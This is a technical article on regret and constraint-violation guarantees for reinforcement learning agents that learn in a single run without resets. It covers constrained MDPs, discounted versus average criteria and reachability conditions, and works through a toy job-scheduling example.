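# Regret and constraint-violation guarantees for reinforcement learning agents that run without resets

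## Constrained learning in a single unbroken run

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities the agent does not know. Often the agent must also satisfy a constraint. For example, a wireless transmitter should use little power without delaying messages too long. The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a second quantity, the utility, whose average or total must reach a threshold.

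Theorists judge a learning method for a CMDP by the total reward the agent forgoes while learning and the total amount by which it misses the threshold, and they try to prove limits on both. Most of these proofs assume that the environment returns to a starting state from time to time. Fewer cover an agent that learns in one continuous run, and even fewer cover one that does so in an environment with too many states to list.

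Yet in many applications nobody can order a reset. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, give inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as examples. Software agents increasingly run this way too. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely, sleeping most of the time, waking when an event arrives, and saving information for the next stretch of work. Sleeping does not reset anything, so the agent's earlier changes persist. The guide covers software architecture and contains no regret or constraint-violation guarantees.

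### A scheduling problem

A CMDP has states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a reward r(s,a), a utility g(s,a) and a threshold b. Rewards and utilities usually lie between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Some papers set an upper limit on a cost and others set a lower limit on a utility, but changing the signs converts one form into the other.

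Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Sub-Linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP*, give two examples of agents that must make decisions over a long period. One is a sensor with a limited battery, which must choose when to sample and transmit. The other is a server that assigns jobs to machines, aiming to finish them quickly while keeping the average queue length acceptable. A toy version of the server, with invented numbers, can illustrate all the definitions. The queue is either short or long. The server can either send the next job to the fastest machine, which finishes it sooner but lets a queue build up, or spread the work across machines.

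| Queue now | Choice | Reward | Utility | Chance that the next queue is short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Fastest machine | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Short | Spread | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Long | Fastest machine | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Long | Spread | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

Utility is 1 when the queue is short, so the threshold b = 0.5 requires the queue to be short at least half the time. Always using the fastest machine earns 1 per step, but the queue is then short only a quarter of the time. Always spreading earns 0.6 per step and keeps the queue short three quarters of the time. The best policy that meets the threshold uses the fastest machine when the queue is short and spreads when it is long. This policy earns 0.8 per step on average and keeps the queue short exactly half the time.

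The best policy may have to be randomized. If the threshold changes slightly, to b = 0.6, the only deterministic policy that meets it is to always spread, which earns 0.6. A scheduler that always spreads when the queue is long, and tosses a coin to decide whether to spread when it is short, meets the threshold exactly and earns 0.72.

### Gain, bias and span

The long-run average reward of a policy is its gain:

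J_r(π) = lim (1/T) · E[ r(s₁,a₁) + … + r(s_T,a_T) ] as T → ∞

J_g(π) is the same average for utility. The constrained problem is to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_g(π) ≥ b.

The gain doesn't depend on the starting state, but a learner has to compare the states its actions lead to. The bias function v(s) makes that comparison possible. Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs*, write it as the expected sum, over the whole future, of each step's reward or utility minus the gain. Under the best scheduling policy at b = 0.5, the utility bias is +0.83 from a short queue and −0.83 from a long one. The span, which is the largest value of v minus the smallest, is 1.67. Starting with a short queue instead of a long one therefore gives an expected 1.67 more short-queue steps over the whole run, with no lasting effect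 beyond that.

The average-reward Bellman equation ties these quantities together. For utility it reads

q(s,a) + J_g = g(s,a) + E[ v(s′) ], with v(s) = Σ π(a|s) q(s,a)

The right side adds the utility of this step to the expected bias of the next state s′. On the left, J_g is the average utility per step, and q(s,a) is the remaining advantage or handicap when the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards. For a short queue and the fastest machine, the right side is 1 + 0.7 × 0.83 − 0.3 × 0.83 = 1.33, and subtracting the gain J_g = 0.5 leaves q = 0.83. Spreading instead gives q = 1.17. An equation of the same form holds for reward, but there the fastest machine has the higher value, 0.33 against 0.07 for spreading.

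That reversal distinguishes constrained learning from ordinary learning. Without a constraint, an optimal policy takes the action with the highest reward q in each state. Here, following that rule means using the fastest machine in both states, which leaves the queue short a quarter of the time. Ghosh and colleagues point out more generally that the greedy policy may not be feasible, so proofs that rely on greediness stop working.

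A second criterion, the discounted value, is the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. Multiplying this sum by 1 − γ puts it on the same scale as a gain. With γ = 0.9, the best scheduling policy has a discounted utility of 0.58 from a short queue and 0.42 from a long one, although its gain is 0.5 from both.

### Regret and violation

Both performance measures are sums along the single trajectory that the agent actually lives through:

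Regret(T) = Σ ( J_r* − r(s_t,a_t) ), Violation(T) = Σ ( b − g(s_t,a_t) ), for t = 1 to T

J_r* is the gain of the best policy that meets the constraint, and it equals 0.8 in the example. Under this definition, surplus utility offsets shortfalls.

Regret and violation are only informative together. A scheduler that uses the fastest machine for 100 steps has a regret of −20, which looks better than optimal, but a violation of roughly 25. One that spreads the work for 100 steps has a regret of 20 and a violation of about −25. A useful guarantee therefore bounds both for the same run, by amounts that grow more slowly than T, so that the bound on each per-step average shrinks towards zero.

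A single run also can't be expected to have zero constraint violation. The best scheduling policy meets its threshold exactly in the long run, but chance alone gives its total utility over 10,000 steps a standard deviation of about 76. Quadrupling the run length doubles the standard deviation.

### What resets do for a learner

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, analyse the episodic set-up, in which the agent acts for H steps, the episode ends, and another begins from a new starting state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total reward remaining in an episode is at most H. Because the designer knows H in advance, this puts a known limit on every value the agent has to estimate, and hence on the harm from a wrong estimate. A reset also erases the effects of past mistakes. For example, if every queue were cleared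 at midnight, bad scheduling in the afternoon would cause delays only until the end of that day.

In an unbroken run the total reward grows without limit, so the span must replace H. The span measures how much better one state can be than another, and so determines how much harm a wrong prediction of the next state can do. Without resets, the environment must also allow some policy to lead the agent back from wherever a mistake has left it. Researchers classify environments as ergodic, unichain or weakly communicating by how freely they allow this.

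The exchange is a poor one for the theorist because the learner does not know the span. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) identifies as a key challenge that the span computed from estimated transition probabilities may be large even when the true span is modest. In the scheduling example, the span of the utility bias is 1 divided by the sum of two probabilities, that of a short queue becoming long and that of a long queue becoming short. Under the best policy, both are 0.3. A learner whose first few observations suggested 0.01 for each would work with a span of 50, thirty times the true value. For unconstrained problems, a classic argument bounds the span of an optimistic estimate by the time needed to travel between states, but Chen and colleagues note that it does not carry over to constrained problems.

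Experiments show that resets also help algorithms in practice. Wan and colleagues ran four popular deep learning algorithms on five simulated robot tasks without resets, then added random resets with a small probability at each step. With Soft Actor-Critic, adding resets improved the final reward rate by about 200 percent on a task where a humanoid has to stand up, but made no real difference on a pushing task. They attribute the benefit to resets keeping the agent in a smaller region of the state space and moving it out of bad states that it failed to leave by itself.

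Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, found much the same with a two-jointed arm that had to reach a series of targets. When they stopped returning the arm to its starting position every 50 steps, most of ten runs failed or learned far more slowly, and the arm often sat still or jammed against the limit of its joint. Making the policy more random whenever performance stalled restored the lost performance. Both studies document the difficulty of exploring without resets, and neither imposed a constraint, which would add to that difficulty.

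### When a table is too large

The toy server has two states, but a real one with ten machines, each holding 0 to 99 jobs, has 10²⁰. A method that keeps a separate entry for each state will never visit most of them. Jin and colleagues recall that the regret of the best table-based methods grows with the square root of the number of states, and that a matching lower bound rules out anything better unless the problem has further structure. For the ten-machine server, that square root is ten billion.

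One way to add structure is to assume it in the environment. A linear CMDP comes with a known list of d features φ(s,a) for each state and action, and satisfies

P(s′|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ(s′)⟩, r(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_r⟩, g(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_g⟩

The angle brackets stand for a weighted sum. The agent knows the features but not μ, and in general it doesn't know θ_r or θ_g either. In the easiest case to picture, there are d basic probability distributions over the next state, and the features are the proportions in which a given state and action mix them. Every q function is also linear in the features, so the agent can learn d weights instead of 10²⁰ entries. A table is the special case with one feature per state–action pair, so the toy server is a linear CMDP with d = 4.

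This is a strong assumption, and real environments will satisfy it only roughly. For the episodic case without constraints, Jin and colleagues showed that if the true transition probabilities lie within ζ of a linear model, regret gains an extra term of order ζdHT. This term comes from what is called approximation error. It grows in proportion to the run length, and more data does not remove it.

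The alternative is to restrict the policy and leave the environment general. A parameterised policy is defined by a finite vector of numbers, typically the weights of a neural network, with far fewer numbers than there are state–action pairs. For the server, the policy could be a formula that turns ten queue lengths into a probability for each machine. The agent learns by making small adjustments to the numbers in the direction that improves the objective. There is still approximation error, but in another form, because the formula may not be able to express the best policy.

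### Putting a price on the constraint

Most of the methods for large problems fold reward and utility into one objective:

J_r(π) + λ ( J_g(π) − b )

The multiplier λ ≥ 0, also known as the dual variable, acts as a price on missing the threshold. A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy for the current price and correcting the price. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, do the second step after each block of H steps. The blocks are only bookkeeping, and nothing resets between them. With a step size η, the rule is

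new λ = λ + η ( Hb − utility collected in the block )

and they clip the result to the range from 0 to 2/κ. Here κ is the Slater margin, the amount by which some policy exceeds the threshold. Always spreading gives the server a utility of 0.75 against a threshold of 0.5, so κ = 0.25 and the cap is 8.

The Lagrange multiplier can be capped because a wide margin makes a large multiplier unnecessary. Suppose the problem has strong duality, meaning that at the optimal multiplier the combined objective has the same best value as the constrained problem. Then the optimal multiplier is at most the difference between J_r* and the gain of the policy with margin κ, divided by κ. For the server, this limit is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.25 = 0.8. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is at most 1/κ. This value grows to infinity as κ approaches zero, which is why the margin appears in so many of the bounds.

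Suppose each block lasts 100 steps, the step size is 0.01 and λ = 0.75. At this value of λ, the fastest machine is still the better choice in both states, so the agent collects about 25 units of utility in the block, below the threshold of 50. λ then rises to 0.75 + 0.01 × (50 − 25) = 1.00. At the new value, spreading is better in both states, so the agent collects about 75 units in the next block and λ falls back to 0.75.

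A smaller step size slows the correction. Starting from λ = 0, the server needs four blocks before λ is large enough to change its behaviour, and the total violation is about 100. With a step size of 0.001, it needs 32 blocks and the violation is about 800, while the reward stays above the optimum. Bai and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in their analysis, where a small step size for the multiplier lowers regret but increases violation.

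Without intervention, the server in this example would keep alternating between its two extreme policies. Averaged over each pair of blocks, it earns 0.8 per step and keeps the queue short half the time, both of which are optimal. But in every second block, the queue is short only half as often as the threshold requires.

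## Choosing between a discounted and a long-run average constraint

Choosing a constraint requires deciding what period it should cover. A long-run average constraint sets a threshold on the gain J_g(π). A discounted constraint sets a threshold on the discounted value, which depends mostly on the beginning of the run because the weight on step t shrinks like γᵗ. The same policy can satisfy one constraint and violate the other.

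### What each criterion leaves out

Suppose a factory never services a machine. The machine works for 500 steps, with utility 1 at each, then breaks for good and gives utility 0 ever after. With γ = 0.99, its normalised discounted utility is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ⁴⁹⁹) = 1 − γ⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

so neglect easily passes a threshold of 0.9, although its long-run average is 0. A second machine does the reverse. It needs 500 steps of setting up, with utility 0, and then works for ever.

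| | Works for 500 steps, then fails | Fails for 500 steps, then works |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted utility, γ = 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Discounted utility, γ = 0.999 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Long-run average utility | 0 | 1 |
| Violation after 500 steps, b = 0.9 | −50 | 450 |
| Violation after 10,000 steps, b = 0.9 | 8,500 | −500 |

The long-run average gives no weight to a bad start of any finite length. Ghosh and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the learner's transient behaviour then does not really matter. For a safety constraint it is also a drawback, because 500 early failures still matter. Cumulative violation reflects them for a while. It is 450 after the second machine's bad start, then falls by 0.1 per step and returns to zero at step 5,000.

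The discounted criterion has the more dangerous weakness for an agent that never stops. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, note that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the same limit on long-run average cost. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that discounted costs push optimisation algorithms towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. In the machine example, servicing reduces reward now, while everything after step 500 carries less than 1 percent of the total weight, so an optimiser has almost nothing to gain from servicing.

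Discounting is the right model when the run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. The discounted sum then equals the expected total before the run ends. If γ = 0.99, the run lasts 100 steps on average, so a machine that survives for 500 steps is good enough. Without such a stopping rule, the long-run average describes the task more directly and requires no discount factor.

### Converting one into the other

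A discount factor close enough to 1 removes most of the disagreement, and the span determines how close it has to be. Take a policy with constant gain J_g and utility bias v. Averaged over the policy's actions, the Bellman equation gives the expected utility at step t as

E[g_t] = J_g + E[v(s_t)] − E[v(s_{t+1})]

Multiply this by (1 − γ)γᵗ and add up over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The left side becomes the normalised discounted utility. The weights on J_g add up to 1. The bias terms nearly cancel, because each later state's bias enters once with weight γᵗ and once with weight −γᵗ⁻¹. What remains is

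(1 − γ)V_g(s) − J_g = (1 − γ)( v(s) − v̄ )

where V_g(s) is the discounted utility from the starting state s and v̄ is a weighted average of the expected bias at later states. Both v(s) and v̄ lie between the smallest and largest values of v, so

| (1 − γ)V_g(s) − J_g | ≤ (1 − γ) × span

For the server in the previous section, with γ = 0.9 and a span of 1.67, the upper limit on the gap is 0.167 and the true gap is 0.08. With a span of 5, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 requires 1 − γ ≤ 0.002, or γ ≥ 0.998. At γ = 0.99, the gap could reach 0.05.

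The neglected machine has a span of 500 because a new machine yields 500 more units of utility than a broken one. At γ = 0.99 the limit on the error is therefore 5, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. Lowering this limit to 0.01 requires γ = 0.99998, and the machine's discounted utility is then just under 0.01.

The conversion is therefore a safeguard only if the designer can bound the span of whatever policy the algorithm returns, not just the span of the best policy. Given a bound of 5, a designer who wants a long-run average of 0.9 can set γ = 0.998 and require a discounted utility of 0.91. Without the bound, a machine that lasts 2,000 steps would pass this test with a discounted utility of 0.98.

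Solving the constrained average-reward problem accurately through discounting requires a γ even closer to 1. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) sets 1 − γ to εκ/128 divided by the sum of two span-type constants, where ε is the target accuracy and κ is the Slater margin. If that sum is 5, ε is 0.1 and κ is 0.25, then γ is about 0.99996. The formula includes κ because the algorithm must tighten the threshold to allow for its errors, and each unit of tightening can reduce the reward by about 1/κ units.

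### What regret can mean under discounting

Regret fits the average criterion naturally because the benchmark J_r* is a single number that the agent can compare with every reward, whatever state it is in. This assumes that the best policy's gain does not depend on the starting state. Ghosh and colleagues recall that sublinear regret is impossible without that condition, even when there is no constraint.

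Discounting the whole run from its first step gives no useful benchmark for long-run performance. With γ = 0.99, over 99 percent of the weight falls on the first 500 steps, when the agent has the least data. If the loss per step is at most 1, the total discounted loss cannot exceed 100, however badly the agent behaves later. So most work on discounted CMDPs studies how many samples an algorithm needs to find a good policy, and evaluates that policy from a fixed distribution of starting states. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* by Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), T is the number of policy updates rather than time steps, and each sample is a whole trajectory that starts afresh. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) assumes that the algorithm can query a simulator.

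In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping*, Zhou, He and Gu (2020) point out that an agent in an unbroken run may never visit some states, in which case it cannot find a near-optimal policy for them. They conclude that counting the samples needed to find such a policy is not a meaningful goal in this setting.

One way out is to restart the discounting at every step. Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, define

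γ-regret(T) = Σ ( (1 − γ)V*(s_t) − r(s_t,a_t) ), for t = 1 to T

where V*(s_t) is the best discounted value available from the agent's current state. They motivate it with an agent in a poor region, separated from a richer one by N intermediate states that each cost a unit of reward. If the run lasts no more than N steps, the agent should stay put, yet average-reward regret still compares it with life in the richer region. A smaller γ gives a benchmark suited to a shorter run, and as γ approaches 1 the measure becomes ordinary regret.

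Because this benchmark depends on the agent's current state, sublinear γ-regret requires no assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes, as Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) observe in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*. But this also means that γ-regret doesn't count the reward lost after an irreversible mistake. Once the machine has broken permanently and no reward is available, the benchmark is zero and the regret stops growing.

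If the environment is weakly communicating, Zamir and colleagues show that γ-regret also controls ordinary regret:

Regret(T) ≤ (1 − γ) × span of V* × T + γ-regret(T)

The span of V* is at most twice the span of the optimal bias. For a bias span of 5 and a run of a million steps, fixing γ at 0.998 means the first term can be as large as 20,000, and it grows in proportion to the run. With 1 − γ = 1/T, which Zamir and colleagues use, it is at most 10. That choice doesn't work for many algorithms, because their bounds also contain a term that grows with 1/(1 − γ). *Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) instead uses 1 − γ = 1/√T, which makes the first term about 5,000 in this example. Zamir and colleagues can use 1/T because they solve the discounted problem to convergence each time the algorithm replans, but their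 method is limited to tabular environments.

*Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs via Approximation by Discounted-Reward MDPs*, by Hong, Chae and colleagues, gives an efficient algorithm with regret of order √T for unconstrained linear problems. The algorithm keeps its plan until a measure of the information in its data has doubled, which can take a number of steps proportional to T. Yu and colleagues explain that this does not work with a constraint, because updating the multiplier λ after so long a wait can change it by an amount of order ηT. Their method uses fixed blocks instead.

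Zhou and colleagues proved an online regret bound with function approximation for discounted problems in their own right. Their model writes each transition probability as a weighted sum of d known features of the state, action and next state, and is a different class from linear MDPs. They define regret as the sum over time of the gap between V*(s_t) and the discounted return that the learner's future behaviour will earn from s_t. This regret is at most of order d√T/(1 − γ)², and no algorithm can do better than order d√T/(1 − γ)^1.5. Without normalisation, each gap can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the upper bound is informative only once T exceeds roughly d²/(1 − γ)². For d = 10, this threshold is a million steps at γ = 0.99 and 25 million at γ = 0.998, before constants and logarithms.

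There appears to be no constrained counterpart, meaning an online bound on both regret and violation for discounted CMDPs with function approximation. One obstacle is that the moving benchmark may not exist at every step. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.6, always spreading meets the server's discounted constraint from a short queue, where it gives 0.80. From a long queue it gives only 0.59, and no other policy does better, so there is no feasible policy to compare the agent with. Someone who needs an online guarantee for a large constrained problem must therefore use the average criterion for now.

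### Surplus that pays for shortfalls

In the usual violation sum, a surplus and the shortfall it offsets can lie any distance apart. An agent that collects utility 1 for 100,000 steps and utility 0 for the next 100,000 has, at b = 0.5, a violation of

0.5 × 200,000 − 100,000 = 0

Checking the sum at every step would not reveal the problem, because the running total stays negative until the end. Some papers, such as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024), take the positive part of the whole sum, which only prevents the final figure from falling below zero.

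A recent algorithm by Yu, Bae and Lee uses the allowance by design. It adds the running violation to the agent's state and applies a penalty when the violation rises. The penalty is zero while the running total is below zero, then steepens to a maximum of 2/κ per unit. An agent with 1,000 units of surplus can therefore miss the threshold without penalty until it has used them up. The benefit is that the multiplier no longer changes, so the reward function stays fixed. The method is the first efficient one to achieve regret and violation of order √T in weakly communicating tabular CMDPs. Whether the same is possible for linear CMDPs remains open.

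A sublinear offsetting sum is still useful. In the episodic setting, *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent* (2022) points out that a policy drawn uniformly from those used during learning will have an arbitrarily small violation if the run is long enough. This holds only on average over the draw. For the alternating server of the previous section, half of all draws yield the policy that misses the threshold, and the operator then uses that policy from then on.

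The stricter measure, which different papers call hard, strong or positive violation, adds up only the shortfalls. Over K episodes it is

Σ [ b − V_g(π_k) ]₊, for k = 1 to K

where V_g(π_k) is the expected utility of the policy used in episode k, b is the threshold for an episode, and [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Under this measure, in the words of *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025), the learner cannot "play largely safe policies in order to recover" from early violations.

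Strict violation needs the expectation because even the best scheduling policy has a long queue half the time, so summing the raw shortfall at each step would add 0.25 per step forever. A sensible version for an unbroken run is Σ [ b − J_g(π_t) ]₊, where J_g(π_t) is the gain of the policy in force at step t. The alternating server has a gain of 0.25 in every second block of 100 steps, so its strict violation reaches 25,000 over 200,000 steps, while its expected offsetting violation only rises and falls by about 25.

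Researchers have bounded the strict measure in several episodic settings. For tabular problems, *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits OptCMDP, an algorithm from *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020), with a bound of order √K. The 2020 paper permits violations during learning as long as their total is sublinear. Primal-dual methods do worse, as their tendency to oscillate would suggest. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves a bound of order K^(13/14) for one of them. Ignoring constants, this limits the total violation over a million episodes to about 370,000, compared with 1,000 for the √K bound. If an episode counts as unsafe when it misses the threshold by more than 0.1, the √K bound allows up to 10,000 unsafe episodes, while the weaker bound allows every episode to be unsafe.

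More recent work has improved on this. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) uses a shrinking safety margin to keep strict violation almost constant, but its regret is of order K^(5/6). For linear CMDPs, *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) reduces both regret and strict violation to order √K, partly by using only estimated shortfalls, never surpluses, in the multiplier update. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) requires the policy in every episode to be safe and still obtains sublinear regret. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also forbids offsetting within an episode by adding up the excess expected cost at each step, which suits hazards where being safe at one time does not make up for danger at another.

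No comparable bound seems to exist for an agent that learns in one unbroken run under the average criterion, but a designer can get cruder protection by restarting the algorithm of Yu and colleagues every W steps, without resetting the environment. The algorithm's guarantee, which limits offsetting violation to order T^(2/3), holds from any starting state. With high probability, the violation in each window is therefore at most of order W^(2/3), and a surplus in one window cannot offset a shortfall in the next. With windows of a million steps, the average shortfall within a window is at most 0.01 times the constants in the bound. However, the agent discards what it has learned at every restart, so its regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

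## Checking which states the agent can reach and return to

Comparing the agent with J_r* at every step is fair only if the agent can still achieve that gain from the state its earlier actions led to. Every proof therefore starts from an assumption about which states the agent can reach. This assumption determines which mathematical tools can be used and which constants appear in the bound.

### Four kinds of environment

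A fixed policy turns the environment into a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. If the chain has finitely many states, some may be transient, meaning the chain eventually leaves them for good. The rest form one or more recurrent classes. Once the chain enters a recurrent class, it never leaves and keeps returning to every state in it.

The standard classification depends on the Markov chains that stationary policies can produce. A stationary policy chooses each action based only on the current state, possibly at random.

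| Environment | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Under every policy, the chain can get from any state to any other, and it has no fixed cycle | Short queue ⇄ long queue, where both transitions are possible whatever the server does |
| Unichain | Every policy has exactly one recurrent class | Booting → (short queue ⇄ long queue), with no return to booting |
| Weakly communicating | Some policy leads from any state to any other, leaving aside states that are transient under every policy | Room 1 ⇄ room 2, where the agent chooses at each step whether to stay or move |
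| None of these | | Working → broken, where servicing keeps a machine working and neglect breaks it for good |

Every ergodic environment is unichain, and every unichain environment is weakly communicating. Feinberg and Yang (2008), in *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment "multichain" if some deterministic policy has two or more recurrent classes. The two rooms are multichain in this sense, because an agent that always stays put never leaves the room it started in. Yu and colleagues instead use the word for the most general class, which contains all the others.

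In ergodic and unichain environments, each policy's gain is the same from every starting state, because the chain always ends up in the same recurrent class. In an ergodic environment, the state distribution also converges under every policy, and every state keeps recurring, so the agent collects data about all of them without exploring on purpose. A unichain environment can lack both properties. For example, a light that switches between red and green at every step has one recurrent class, but the probability that it is red at step t never converges. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2022) excludes such cycles from its definition of unichain. *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs with General Parameterization* (Satheesh and Aggarwal, 2026) allows them.

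In a weakly communicating environment, a policy's gain can depend on the starting state, as it does for the agent that always stays put, but the best unconstrained gain does not, because an agent in the wrong room can move first. Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, proves that no weaker condition on the transitions guarantees this. If the environment is not weakly communicating, the best gain depends on the starting state for a whole region of possible reward values, not just for a few coincidental ones.

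### Testing the condition

Someone who knows which transitions are possible can check whether an environment is weakly communicating by looking for paths in a graph, which takes polynomial time in the number of states.

The unichain condition is harder to check because it covers every policy, and 100 states with two actions each allow about 10³⁰ deterministic policies. Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast test for every environment would give a fast method for every problem in the class NP. His proof turns a logical formula into an environment in which some policy has two recurrent classes exactly when some assignment of truth values makes the formula true.

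Many practical cases are easier to check. Feinberg and Yang give a polynomial-time test for environments in which some state, such as the empty queue, recurs under every policy. The test starts with a set containing only the empty queue. It deletes every action that could lead into the set from outside, adds any state that has no actions left, and repeats. If the set grows to include all states, no policy can avoid the empty queue forever, so every policy has only one recurrent class.

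For the ten-machine server with 10²⁰ states, even a polynomial-time test is impractical, so the argument has to rely on how the system works. If at every step there is some chance that no job arrives and a busy machine finishes one, then a long enough run of such steps empties all the queues under any policy, and the environment is unichain. It isn't ergodic, though, because a scheduler that never uses the third machine never returns to the states in which that machine has jobs. Ergodicity is a demanding assumption for a large system because every policy, even a bad one, must keep visiting every state.

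### The constants in the bounds

Regret bounds contain constants that measure how quickly the agent moves around the environment. The values below are for the toy server.

| Constant | Meaning | Toy server | Policies it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing time | Steps until the state distribution is close to its long-run form, from the worst start | 7 | All |
| Hitting time | 1 divided by the smallest long-run share of time spent in any state | 4 | All |
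| Entry time | Expected steps to enter the recurrent class, from the worst start | 0 | All in the policy class |
| Target time | Expected steps to reach a state drawn from the long-run distribution | 5 | All in the policy class |
| Diameter | Expected steps between the two states furthest apart, by the fastest route | 3.3 | The fastest for each pair |
| Span of the utility bias | Largest difference between two states in expected total utility | 1.67 | The best feasible policy |

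Chen and colleagues use the mixing time and the hitting time to analyze ergodic problems. For the mixing time, they count a distribution as close to the long-run one when the absolute differences between their probabilities add up to at most 1/4. The server mixes most slowly if it spreads the work when the queue is short and uses the fastest machine when the queue is long. It then leaves either state with probability 0.1 at each step, so the total difference shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step and first drops below 1/4 after seven steps.

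The hitting time is at least the number of states, because the long-run shares add up to 1 and the smallest of S shares is therefore at most 1/S. This makes the constant impractically large for problems with many states. Chen and colleagues assume that the run lasts at least 30 times the number of actions times the larger of the two constants. For a server with 10²⁰ states and ten actions, that is at least 3 × 10²² steps, or about a billion years at a million steps per second.

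Satheesh and Aggarwal replace both constants with the entry time and the target time, which remain finite in a unichain environment even when the state distribution never settles. But the target time is at least (n − 1)/2 for a recurrent class of n states, and a fixed cycle through the n states reaches this minimum. Their bound on the mean squared error of an average over N steps is proportional to the square of the target time divided by N. A guarantee can therefore still depend on the number of states through the target time, even if that number does not appear in it.

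The span doesn't have to grow with the number of states. Chen and colleagues note that in ergodic environments it is at most on the order of the mixing time, and it can be much smaller.

### Which constants an operator can estimate

*Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) constructs a confidence interval for the mixing time of one fixed policy from a single long trajectory. The regret bound uses the maximum mixing time over all policies, including many that the agent will never run, so this interval doesn't determine the value in the bound.

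The span of the best policy is hard to bound because the agent doesn't know which policy is best. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no fixed number of samples is enough to find a tight upper bound on this span, even in ergodic environments with three states and two actions where the algorithm can sample any transition. The proof uses an environment in which the best policy changes when one reward, R, passes 1/2. The span is 1/2 when R is just below that value and R(1 + p)/p when R is just above it, where p is a small transition probability. With p = 0.001, the span jumps from 1/2 to about 500. An algorithm would therefore have to distinguish values of R on either side of 1/2 however close they are, such as 0.4999 and 0.5001 or closer. The result also applies to constrained problems, because a constrained problem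 with threshold b = 0 is effectively unconstrained.

For unconstrained problems, *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) credits Boone and Zhang with an online algorithm that does not need to know the optimal span, even though its regret bound depends on it. For constrained problems, however, Yu et al. and Wei et al. both assume that the algorithm knows the relevant policy's spans for reward and utility.

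An operator can often get an upper bound on the span from knowledge of the system. Suppose that under a given policy the queue empties within M steps on average, whatever its current state. The expected total reward before it empties is then at most M(1 − J_r) above what J_r per step would give, and at most MJ_r below it. The biases of any two states therefore differ by at most M, and the same argument works for utility. If the operator can show that the queue empties this quickly under every policy, M bounds every span.

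### A linear program over visit frequencies

If the transition probabilities are known, a constrained problem can be written without mentioning policies at all. Let x(s,a) be the long-run share of steps in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. The problem is then to maximise

Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to

Σ x(s,a) g(s,a) ≥ b, x(s,a) ≥ 0, Σ x(s,a) = 1

and, for every state s,

Σ x(s,a) over actions a = Σ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′) over all pairs (s′,a′)

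The last condition means that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. Everything is linear in x, so this is a linear program. Wei and colleagues turn a solution into a policy that, in state s, takes action a with probability x(s,a) divided by the sum of x(s,a′) over all actions a′.

For the toy server with b = 0.6, the solution assigns frequency 0.3 to using the fastest machine with a short queue, 0.3 to spreading with a short queue, and 0.4 to spreading with a long one. The short-queue frequencies add up to 0.6, as required, which matches the frequency of entering that state, 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The reward is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. When the queue is short, the best policy for this threshold uses the fastest machine with probability 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

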